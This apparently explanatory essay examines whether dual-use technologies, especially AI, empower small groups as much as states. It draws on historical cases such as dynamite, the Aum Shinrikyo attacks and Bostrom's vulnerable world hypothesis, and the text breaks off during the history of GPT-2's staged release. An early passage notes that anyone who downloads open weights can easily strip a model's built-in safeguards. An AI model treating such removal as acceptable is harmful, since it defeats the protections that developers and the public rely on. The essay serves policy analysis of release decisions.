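# Dual-use technology, small groups and states: who gains from powerful tools, and what follows for open release

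## What it means to say that a tool empowers small groups as much as states

Dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that predicts how proteins fold, for example, can speed up the search for a drug or help someone design a toxin. Some dual-use technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), are also general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy, as they use electricity and computing. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, cited in the Brookings commentary *Cascading chaos* (2022), likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to an aeroplane or a tank, because it mostly improves equipment that already exists. AI can allow a submarine to continue an attack mission without a data link to its base.

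Some writers hold that dual-use technologies empower small groups as much as they empower states. A small group here means an individual or a handful of people without a state's resources. Others reply that money, computing power, skilled people and early access keep the advantage with states and a few large firms. Much of this long-standing disagreement is real, but some of it arises because "as much as" can mean at least three things.

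### The terms of the dispute

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer releases open weights by publishing them for anyone to download, run and modify, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor and limit its use or withdraw access. The image generator Midjourney works this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their data and code.

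A developer that keeps a model closed can release its weights at any later time, but it cannot undo a release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the developer's built-in safeguards, a step that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as relatively easy.

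A download is not yet a capability, though. Most tools need complements, the other things without which they have no effect: skilled people, laboratories, computing power, money. The design of a pathogen does nothing for a person who has no laboratory and has never handled a culture. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, dates effective access from the moment when an actor has both the model and its complements. Where a task needs several things at once, the slowest to arrive sets the date. This applies to the models themselves. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that, at the frontier, the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. (One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes large open models itself, so it has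 a stake in that conclusion.)

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's performance on a harmful task. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the tool with people who have only, say, the internet, because the tool is rarely the only source of help. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions a charge sheet over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. In it, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the principal accused learned about building a rocket-type explosive from YouTube and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's uplift would be whatever it added to what YouTube alone could have taught, and a charge sheet cannot establish how much that was.

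A substitute is another way to get an adequate version of a capability that someone withholds. Commey lists the main routes: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a copy on another model's outputs), access bought through intermediaries, and the release of a comparable model by a competitor or a foreign developer. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. A rival's model might be good enough for finding flaws in software but useless for running a whole intrusion unaided. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what tools and substitutes already allow. Reviewers of AI releases later adopted this measure.

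The offence–defence balance is how much it costs to attack compared with how much it costs to defend. Scholars of war used the term for weapons such as the machine gun long before Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended it to published knowledge in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They draw on the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between publishing a program's code and publishing a map of an army's minefields. Publishing the code tends to help defenders, because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of a flaw can fix it. Publishing the map would help only the attacker, because outsiders have little to teach the army about its own mines. The balance also depends on whether defenders act. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that an attacker who invests something has the advantage over a defender who invests nothing, whatever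 the technology.

### Three readings and an invented example

The claim can mean that a tool adds as much capability to a small group as to a state, which can be called the equal-gain reading. Some enthusiasts go further. In *Power to the people*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that language models benefit ordinary people disproportionately. He says that electricity, computers and GPS reached governments or armies first, then companies, and finally individuals, and that language models reverse this order. He is writing about benefits, not weapons, but his claim also compares how much different groups gain from a tool.

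The narrower-gap reading is about the ratio of a state's capabilities to a small group's. A group may gain much less than a state in absolute terms and still catch up proportionally. Brookings took this view in 2022, when it said cheap commercial AI was spreading in ways that "level the playing field" between states and the nonstate actors they confront.

On the threshold reading, the claim is that the tool raises small groups to the level of capability at which an actor can cause mass harm, however strong everyone else is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a version of this claim, that AI could let terrorists carry out large-scale attacks that only nation-states could manage before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes", an imagined world in which anyone can build a nuclear weapon from simple materials, is the extreme case.

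Suppose that a tool raises a state's capability from 1,000 to 10,000 units and a small group's from 1 to 100, and that causing mass harm requires 50 units. These numbers are invented, as are those in the two variants below.

| Invented case | State | Small group | Gains | State-to-group ratio | Group reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1,000 → 10,000 | 1 → 100 | 9,000 against 99 | 1,000:1 → 100:1 | Yes |
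| Runaway state | 1,000 → 1,000,000 | 1 → 100 | 999,000 against 99 | 1,000:1 → 10,000:1 | Yes |
| Small equal gain | 1,000 → 1,030 | 1 → 31 | 30 against 30 | 1,000:1 → about 33:1 | No |

In the main example, the equal-gain reading is wrong, because the state gains about ninety times as much power as the group. The narrower-gap reading is right, because the state's power grows tenfold and the group's a hundredfold. The threshold reading is also right. Observers could therefore truthfully report that the tool overwhelmingly favours the state, that it narrows the gap, or that it lets a handful of people kill on a large scale.

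The variants show that the readings are only loosely connected. An equal gain always narrows the ratio: if a state has S units, a group has s, and both gain g, the ratio falls from S/s to (S+g)/(s+g) whenever the state starts ahead. But the ratio can also narrow without an equal gain, as the main example shows. Neither an equal gain nor a narrower ratio determines whether the group crosses the threshold. Both comparative readings fail in the variant where the state pulls far ahead, yet the group is exactly as dangerous as before. If both sides gain 30 units, both readings hold, but nobody new can cause mass harm.

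That last pattern resembles how some analysts saw AI a year ago. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on the future of defence, describes AI as lowering the talent, materials and time that potent threats require, but says it did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. That judgement applies to November 2025, and capabilities have changed since.

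Real capability is not a single number, and nobody can say where "50" lies. Different kinds of harm also have different thresholds. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, focuses mostly on harm well below the catastrophic level, in which small groups use cheap, partly autonomous drones to attack chosen people from a distance. He argues that terrorists will accept a crude weapon that sometimes hits the wrong target, while most armies would not, so a modest open model that runs on simple hardware may be enough for them. He compares this to programming, where AI has made mediocre engineers good and enabled non-engineers to build software. On the invented scale, such an attack might take 10 units rather than 50, so a group that never comes close to being able to cause mass harm could still carry it out. Fishman discloses that his company, Cinder, sells safety services to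 AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in people taking misuse seriously. His argument about lower standards does not depend on that interest, but it is a forecast, and he expects attacks of this kind within a few years.

The distinction between these readings matters because they address different worries. Equal gains and narrower gaps concern the distribution of power, or who can resist, bargain with or coerce whom, while the threshold concerns safety. Showing that states gain far more than small groups would refute the equal-gain reading and perhaps, with better figures, the narrower-gap reading, but not the threshold reading. The state's 10,000 units do not protect the victims of a group with 100 unless the state has spent some of them on defences that raise the requirement for mass harm from 50 to above 100. Conversely, proof that no small group could ever reach the threshold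 would not show whether citizens had gained or lost power relative to their governments.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, worries about misuse by both small and large actors. *The Adolescence of Technology* treats misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, as one risk and misuse by large actors, up to AI-enabled totalitarianism, as another.

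### The opposing claim

The opposing case rests on access asymmetries, which are differences in how soon, how fully or at what scale actors can use a capability. Its defenders can grant that small groups gain something, but they hold that states and large firms gain earlier and gain more. They also hold that a tool everyone can in theory use will in practice most benefit those who already have the other resources needed to use it well. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay, contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed, with AI systems, which are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

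In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model in which an AI system's performance is p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training and f is the efficiency with which money turns into performance. Efficiency rises over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a given budget also buys more performance each year, and this performance effect benefits the largest spenders as well.

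In an imaginary example, "Capability X" appears once a model passes some level of performance. The largest investor reaches it first, then a mid-sized company. Eventually an individual can afford to train a model that has it, but by then the largest investor has moved on to something better. Leaders have also been raising their budgets, which extends their lead. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The main exception is when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending beyond that point improves accuracy very little, so latecomers catch up.

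This is probably the clearest statement of why the powerful stay ahead, but it offers no reassurance on the threshold reading, because the individual does eventually get Capability X. The leader's advantage provides only time, which the leader can waste. A developer who publishes a model's weights can also shorten that time, since the individual then needs only to run the model, not train it.

To reach the threshold, a counter-argument must show that small groups lack the other things they need to use the tool, or that the tool also strengthens defence. Byman and Subrahmanian make both arguments in a CSIS analysis. Attacks often fail because the attackers are frightened, inexperienced or disorganised, and an advanced operation needs trust, financing and practice that software does not provide. In biology, tacit knowledge (learned at the bench rather than from a text), materials and laboratories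 remain major constraints. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect low-level actors to become modestly more competent, not a wave of sophisticated attacks. Authorities, meanwhile, can use AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and to track vehicles from drone and satellite images. The two still see a risk of mass-casualty attempts, more likely from nihilists and apocalyptic cults, who have no supporters to alienate.

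The two sides disagree on two questions of fact. The first is whether small groups are kept from causing mass harm by a lack of things AI can supply, such as knowledge or code, or of things it cannot, such as a working laboratory and people who trust each other. The second is whether having more capable AI protects against people using less capable AI. Pilz and colleagues think it often will in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find vulnerabilities before a weaker one exploits them. They are much less sure about biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one.

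### The decisions that depend on it

The most obvious decision this affects is whether to publish weights. For many people, a narrower gap between the strong and the weak is a reason to publish, and Tse and colleagues count the "diffusion of power" beyond a small set of powerful countries and laboratories among the benefits of open release. The threshold reading is a reason not to publish, because nobody can recall the weights if the judgement turns out wrong. In Commey's account, release both narrows the gap between well-resourced and constrained actors and raises the total capability in circulation, so the answer depends on who gains and what they do with it. Supporters of openness add that having more people examine a model improves collective defence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) counters that an attacker needs only one successful exploit,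 while a defender has to guard against all of them. Swire's contrast between program code and the map of a minefield suggests that neither side is right in general, because capabilities differ in which of the two they more closely resemble.

A developer that keeps a capable model on its own servers still has to decide who can use it. It can open the service to every paying customer, or give selected defenders access before the public, an arrangement known as a defender-first window. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that the gap between the most and least capable attackers will shrink if AI that can carry out attacks becomes widespread, and persist if only a few providers have it and restrict access. People who worry about AI lowering the threshold for carrying out attacks would want that gap to persist. Those more concerned about concentrated power would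 object, because the providers would be choosing which organisations become powerful.

Governments and companies must also choose what to defend, and that choice depends heavily on which threshold they have in mind. One defence against engineered pathogens is to screen orders for synthetic DNA before a supplier fills them. Fishman expects drone attacks, and wants likely targets to install electronic countermeasures and physical barriers. Money spent on either defence does nothing against the other threat. Bengio and colleagues reviewed such measures early in 2026 and found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work where AI is involved.

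## Up to 2020: the argument that inventions would arm individuals, and the record against it

### Dynamite and open innovation

In 1867 Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, the first high explosive that people could store and set off with reasonable safety. He wanted to sell a better explosive to industry. In 1881 a Russian revolutionary group, Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will"), used dynamite to assassinate Tsar Alexander II. Bombings by anarchists, nationalists and others followed on every inhabited continent.

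The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin made this episode a central case in her book *Power to the People* (2020), which is unrelated to Karpathy's essay on language models of the same title. In an article drawn from the same research, *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), Cronin says the attacks killed or injured thousands of civilians. Almost anyone could get explosives, because hardware stores and mail-order sellers sold them to the public. A pound of dynamite cost 36 cents in Oregon.

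Cronin wanted to know why violent people take up some inventions and ignore others. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a retired US Marine officer's review of her book, gives her list of the features they look for. The weapon should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It also helps if it works in many settings, combines well with other new technologies, has symbolic force and can be put to uses its inventor never imagined. Dynamite had all of these features. New undersea telegraph cables carried news of each bombing around the world, and mass-market newspapers printed the details. Armies had little use for dynamite because it was too shattering and unstable for long-range artillery, so bombers learned to use it in small devices before soldiers did.

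Cronin found reports of 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits her view that attacks follow supply but does not prove it, since such factories were presumably near mines, railways and industrial cities, where many of the bombers and their targets also lived.

Governments were slow to restrict dynamite because their railways and mines depended on it, and Nobel could not control it through his patents. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply by Cronin, quotes her count of as many as 125 varieties of dynamite, many of them imitations. European countries eventually regulated explosives, and bombings there declined. The United States did not regulate them, and Hammes reports 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists there between 1867 and 1934. He adds that the American attacks stopped only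 after the country dealt with the social grievances behind them. The comparison supports regulation, but it does not show how much of the decline in European bombings was due to regulation and how much to politics.

Cronin calls the late nineteenth century a period of open innovation. Under open innovation, companies and hobbyists develop new technologies, the public can buy them, and users adapt them without needing to understand how they work. Under closed innovation, which produced nuclear weapons and radar, governments pay for expensive programmes and restrict access through secrecy and security clearances. She argues that most military thinking comes from the twentieth century, when innovation was closed, and fits the present badly. From about 1993 the US government deliberately opened technologies it had paid for, including the internet and satellite navigation, to commercial development.

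A government can therefore turn a closed technology into an open one, as Cronin's other main case, the Kalashnikov rifle, also shows. The Soviet Union kept the AK-47 secret even from its allies after adopting it in 1948. Under Khrushchev it began to use the rifle as a kind of currency abroad, and factories in China, Egypt and eastern Europe were soon making copies. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She thinks the rifle contributed to this change but warns that it was not the only cause. Decolonisation and superpower support for insurgents are obvious others.

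Dynamite and the Kalashnikov are good evidence for the narrower-gap reading of the claim that technology empowers small groups, but they give little support to the equal-gain reading. States also used high explosives, radio and the aeroplane, and in the First World War they did so on a scale that no anarchist could approach. Dynamite did not bring small groups near a catastrophe threshold either. The bomb on Wall Street in 1920 killed 30 people and wounded over 300. Cronin does not claim otherwise. She argues that such weapons matter because they help individuals mobilise others and extend their reach, which they can do even when they are far inferior to what states have.

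Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, objects that Cronin treats the choice as one between order and anarchy, and so neglects how technology also enables harmful action by states. She adds that the features that make a tool attractive to terrorists, such as low cost and ease of use, also make it useful to everyone else. Cronin replies that her book is about how nonstate actors innovate and does not present states as benevolent. Randall Law, who introduces the reviews, points out that the history Cronin relies on omits what he calls the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials after the American Civil War. Lynch mobs needed officials who would tolerate or join them, not a new explosive, so a theory centred on inventions will tend to miss violence of that kind.

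### Joy and knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the argument from bombs to catastrophic weapons in an essay for *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) pointed out that the worst weapons of the twentieth century had been hard to make. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

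The other part of Joy's argument is that some new technologies can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply, so the harm it does need not depend on how much its maker can produce. Joy recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a plague. He remarked that the world was lucky that Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent letter bombs for years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

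Joy made the threshold claim in its purest form, predicting that the complements would cease to matter. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. Genetic engineering did advance quickly, so biology became the main test of whether knowledge alone is enough.

### Bostrom's urn

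In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out the argument in general terms. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

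Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Foreign scientists would have found it independently. Banning the materials would have meant trying to run a society without metal, glass or electricity. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people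 abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials.

The difficulty of making nuclear weapons was a fact of physics that nobody chose and that Szilard could not have known in advance. None of this shows that there are weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

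The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts. States have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. The world has too little capacity for global governance to reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital interests are at stake. And people's motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

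He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people. As a share of population, it is over twice the combined toll of both world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. This threshold is much higher than in most debates about terrorism, where thousands of deaths would count as a catastrophe.

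Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Bostrom's type | Who causes the devastation | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups with apocalyptic motives, because mass destruction has become easy | A nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to use destructive force | A nuclear balance in which whoever strikes first wins safely |
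| Type 2b | A great many ordinary actors, each doing slight damage for private gain | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type 0 | Nobody on purpose, because the technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Only Type 1 in Bostrom's typology is about small groups. He treats the danger from states, such as the two superpowers that held 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986, as a separate vulnerability that better domestic policing would not cure. The typology therefore does not imply that states can be trusted with powerful tools.

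Within Type 1, the easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in such a world, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. If a year's work by the same team could produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people who had never met could destroy civilisation by each destroying a city.

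### The arithmetic of many actors

Bostrom says this conclusion almost follows from the law of large numbers. Suppose N people are capable of an attack and each independently has a probability p of carrying one out in a given year. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the chance depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of attacks per year.

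The table takes p to be one in a million. That figure is an assumption, and so are the numbers of capable people.

| Capable people | Average attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

When a technology spreads from a thousand specialists to a million people with ordinary training, a remote risk thus becomes a likely one, even if nobody's motives change. The result depends just as much on what "capable" means. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of a successful attack from a million people who could make an attempt is about 1% a year.

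The assumption of independence is false, but the error can go in either direction. People often act in groups. If the million belong to a thousand organisations of a thousand members each, and everyone in an organisation attacks or refrains together, the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 63% to 0.1%. The average is still one attack a year, because when an organisation attacks, all thousand members do. Shared causes such as a war or a new ideology have a similar, milder effect. If p is zero in nine years out of ten and one in 100,000 in the tenth, its average is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack in a randomly chosen year is about 10%. In general, for a given average, this kind of dependence makes years without attacks more common and increases the number of attacks in the years that have them.

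Imitation does not change the chance of a first attack, but it raises the number that follow. Hammes describes how each successful anarchist bombing drew more people to anarchism, which led to more bombings. Bostrom likewise expects one nuclear attack by an individual to give others the idea. Policing after the first attack could bring the number of later attacks back down.

Motive and capability may also be linked. If becoming capable takes a doctorate and a job in a secure laboratory, capable people have spent years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, so p could be lower among specialists than in the general population. On the other hand, people who want to cause harm may seek out the training. Insiders have done harm. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory, though a later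 review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. A small group can also gain destructive power by taking over part of a state, without inventing or downloading anything. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the failure of money

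The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best available test, because it had both apocalyptic motives and resources. A 1995 US Senate staff study estimated that it had tens of thousands of followers worldwide and around a billion dollars in assets. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

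The cult also tried to make biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructed its chemical and biological programmes, drawing on interviews with key members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The biological programme failed. Aum tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax against the public, but neither is known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, gave part of the explanation at the report's launch. He said a properly trained person can follow a recipe to make chemical weapons, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The report's second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added further evidence from insiders about the difficulties the cult had met.

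Even the chemical attack, the cult's greatest success, killed fewer people than the Wall Street bomb of 1920. Yet the injuries show that the group was willing to kill indiscriminately and had got part of the way to killing on a large scale. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, found that sceptics cited Aum for its difficulties, while others treated it as a precedent.

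Alarm prevailed at the time. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. In the quarter-century since the Tokyo attack, no small group has killed hundreds of people with such weapons. The terrorists who killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 used hijacked airliners instead.

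Twenty-five years without such an attack would have been practically impossible if the yearly chance had been 63%, as in the table for a million capable people. At 10% a year, a run this long would happen about 7% of the time, and at 2% about 60% of the time. The record therefore refutes the predictions of the 1990s fairly well, but it is compatible with a risk that most governments would consider intolerable. Few people had the capability in those years, so we cannot infer from the record what would happen if a new tool increased their number a thousandfold.

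### The Soviet programme and tacit knowledge

State programmes also struggled to make biological weapons, which suggests that Aum's failure was not due only to unusual incompetence. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted about two decades. The programme was dangerous, and an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, but it struggled even with such a large workforce. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares state and terrorist programmes and concludes that they were seldom held back by a lack of materials or published science. The main obstacles were too few experienced people, and organisations that prevented those people from working together.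 Soviet secrecy made this worse by keeping teams from knowing about each other's work and learning from each other's mistakes.

Her argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and from colleagues. Kathleen Vogel makes a similar case in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012). One of her examples is the 2002 announcement that American scientists had assembled a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Many commentators took this as proof that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel found that the laboratory's success had depended on hands-on skills its members had built up over years, which a reader of the published paper would not have had. Publication therefore did not hand over the capability, which is close to a direct answer to Joy.

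The argument has limits. The Soviet Union wanted an arsenal it could store and deliver in war, while a terrorist can make do with far less. The size of the Soviet workforce is therefore a poor guide to the size of the smallest team that could cause a catastrophe. An agent that spreads from person to person would also make large-scale production less important. Tacit knowledge can also move with the people who have it. The same survey of the literature repeatedly mentions fears that Soviet weapons scientists would scatter and sell their expertise after 1991, although its authors disagreed about how much this would help terrorists.

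More fundamentally, the barrier may not last. Businesses make money by selling products that spare customers from learning difficult skills. Nobel did this with nitroglycerine, which had been notoriously dangerous to handle, and Cronin makes the same point about smartphones, whose owners can steer a drone without knowing how either device works. If biotechnology companies do the same for laboratory work, the barrier Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel describe will turn out to be a long delay rather than a permanent defence. In the 2020s, researchers began running controlled trials to test whether AI models can supply the missing guidance.

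### Hanson's objections

In November 2018, the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, an empirical claim that many people in the technology world draw from Bostrom's argument. He had never seen a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes.

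He quotes two others with similar views. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

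These findings count against the claim that individuals have already become steadily more destructive. They weigh less against Bostrom, who predicts a sudden change if humanity invents the wrong technology, not a smooth rise beforehand. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, the data would have looked reassuring until the day of Szilard's discovery. Cost per unit of lethality can also mislead. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay to develop what they steal, and the same is true of anyone who downloads a published design or a model's weights.

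Hanson also objects to how Bostrom reasons. He fears that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario that calls for more government, someone can imagine another that calls for less, and there may be no good way to weigh them. He thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to extreme fears about nanotechnology. Bostrom had said he would skip the disadvantages of stronger governance because they were already well known. Hanson answers that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance should also look for unfamiliar harms.

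### Preventive policing, global governance and the power they create

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks halting technological progress would be impossible and disastrous. He prefers "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. This can delay the danger, but it does not help where destruction stays easier than defence.

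Changing people's motives looks equally weak against small groups. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require. One, ten, a hundred and a thousand might be about equally likely, and halving the number makes a difference only if the requirement lies between the old number and the new one. If every tenfold step is equally likely, halving covers about 0.3 of a step. This lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the uncertainty covers three steps, and by 5 if it covers six. The same reasoning applies to police who catch half of all plotters, which helps to explain why Bostrom wants interception that almost never fails.

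That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also be needed, because a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere could start in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, and because states themselves might have reasons to use a devastating weapon.

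Bostrom would in effect address the threshold problem by making the relative gap between states and individuals as wide as possible. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority crush unpopular ways of living, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. He also concedes that stronger control at home could make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively.

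These worries have some historical support. Cronin's book covers the Palmer Raids of 1919, in which the US government, alarmed by anarchist violence, carried out widespread repression of immigrants. Law argues that early nineteenth-century governments developed the surveillance state in response to a largely imaginary threat from small terrorist groups. A state can expand its powers against dangerous individuals without any black ball, and may keep those powers when the danger turns out to be small.

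Bostrom's main reply is that a society that waits until the danger is obvious may have only days or hours to act, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the wrong hands, and he accepts that it amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the risk, he proposes requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and letting officials see only the information they legitimately need. He argues that a careful project in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny if it replaced a hasty one during a crisis, and that even if the risk rose, protection against mass destruction might be worth it.

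The argument about timing is good, but it assumes that those who control the system will keep their promises in an emergency, when the safeguards would be under most pressure. Its weight also depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, as Bostrom says, and he gives no probability. He treats the possibility of a black ball as one reason to build such a system, to be weighed against other considerations, and does not judge overall whether the world should build it.

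His more immediate proposals are much narrower. They include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers, and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He would also have a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Researchers could still get DNA, but those companies would decide who may use the technology, as with hosted access to an AI model.

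## 2019 to 2024: the first disputes over publishing AI models

### GPT-2 and the staged release

For most of the 2010s, AI researchers published their papers, and often their code and trained models, without asking who might misuse them. In February 2019 the American laboratory OpenAI broke with this practice by withholding the best version of GPT-2, a newly announced language model that could write coherent paragraphs.

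OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment and OpenAI's reasons for it.

| 2019 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| February | The model with 124 million parameters |
| May | The 355-million model, and sample texts from all four sizes to help people build detectors |
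| August | The 774-million model and a first version of the report |
| November | The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and code for a detector |

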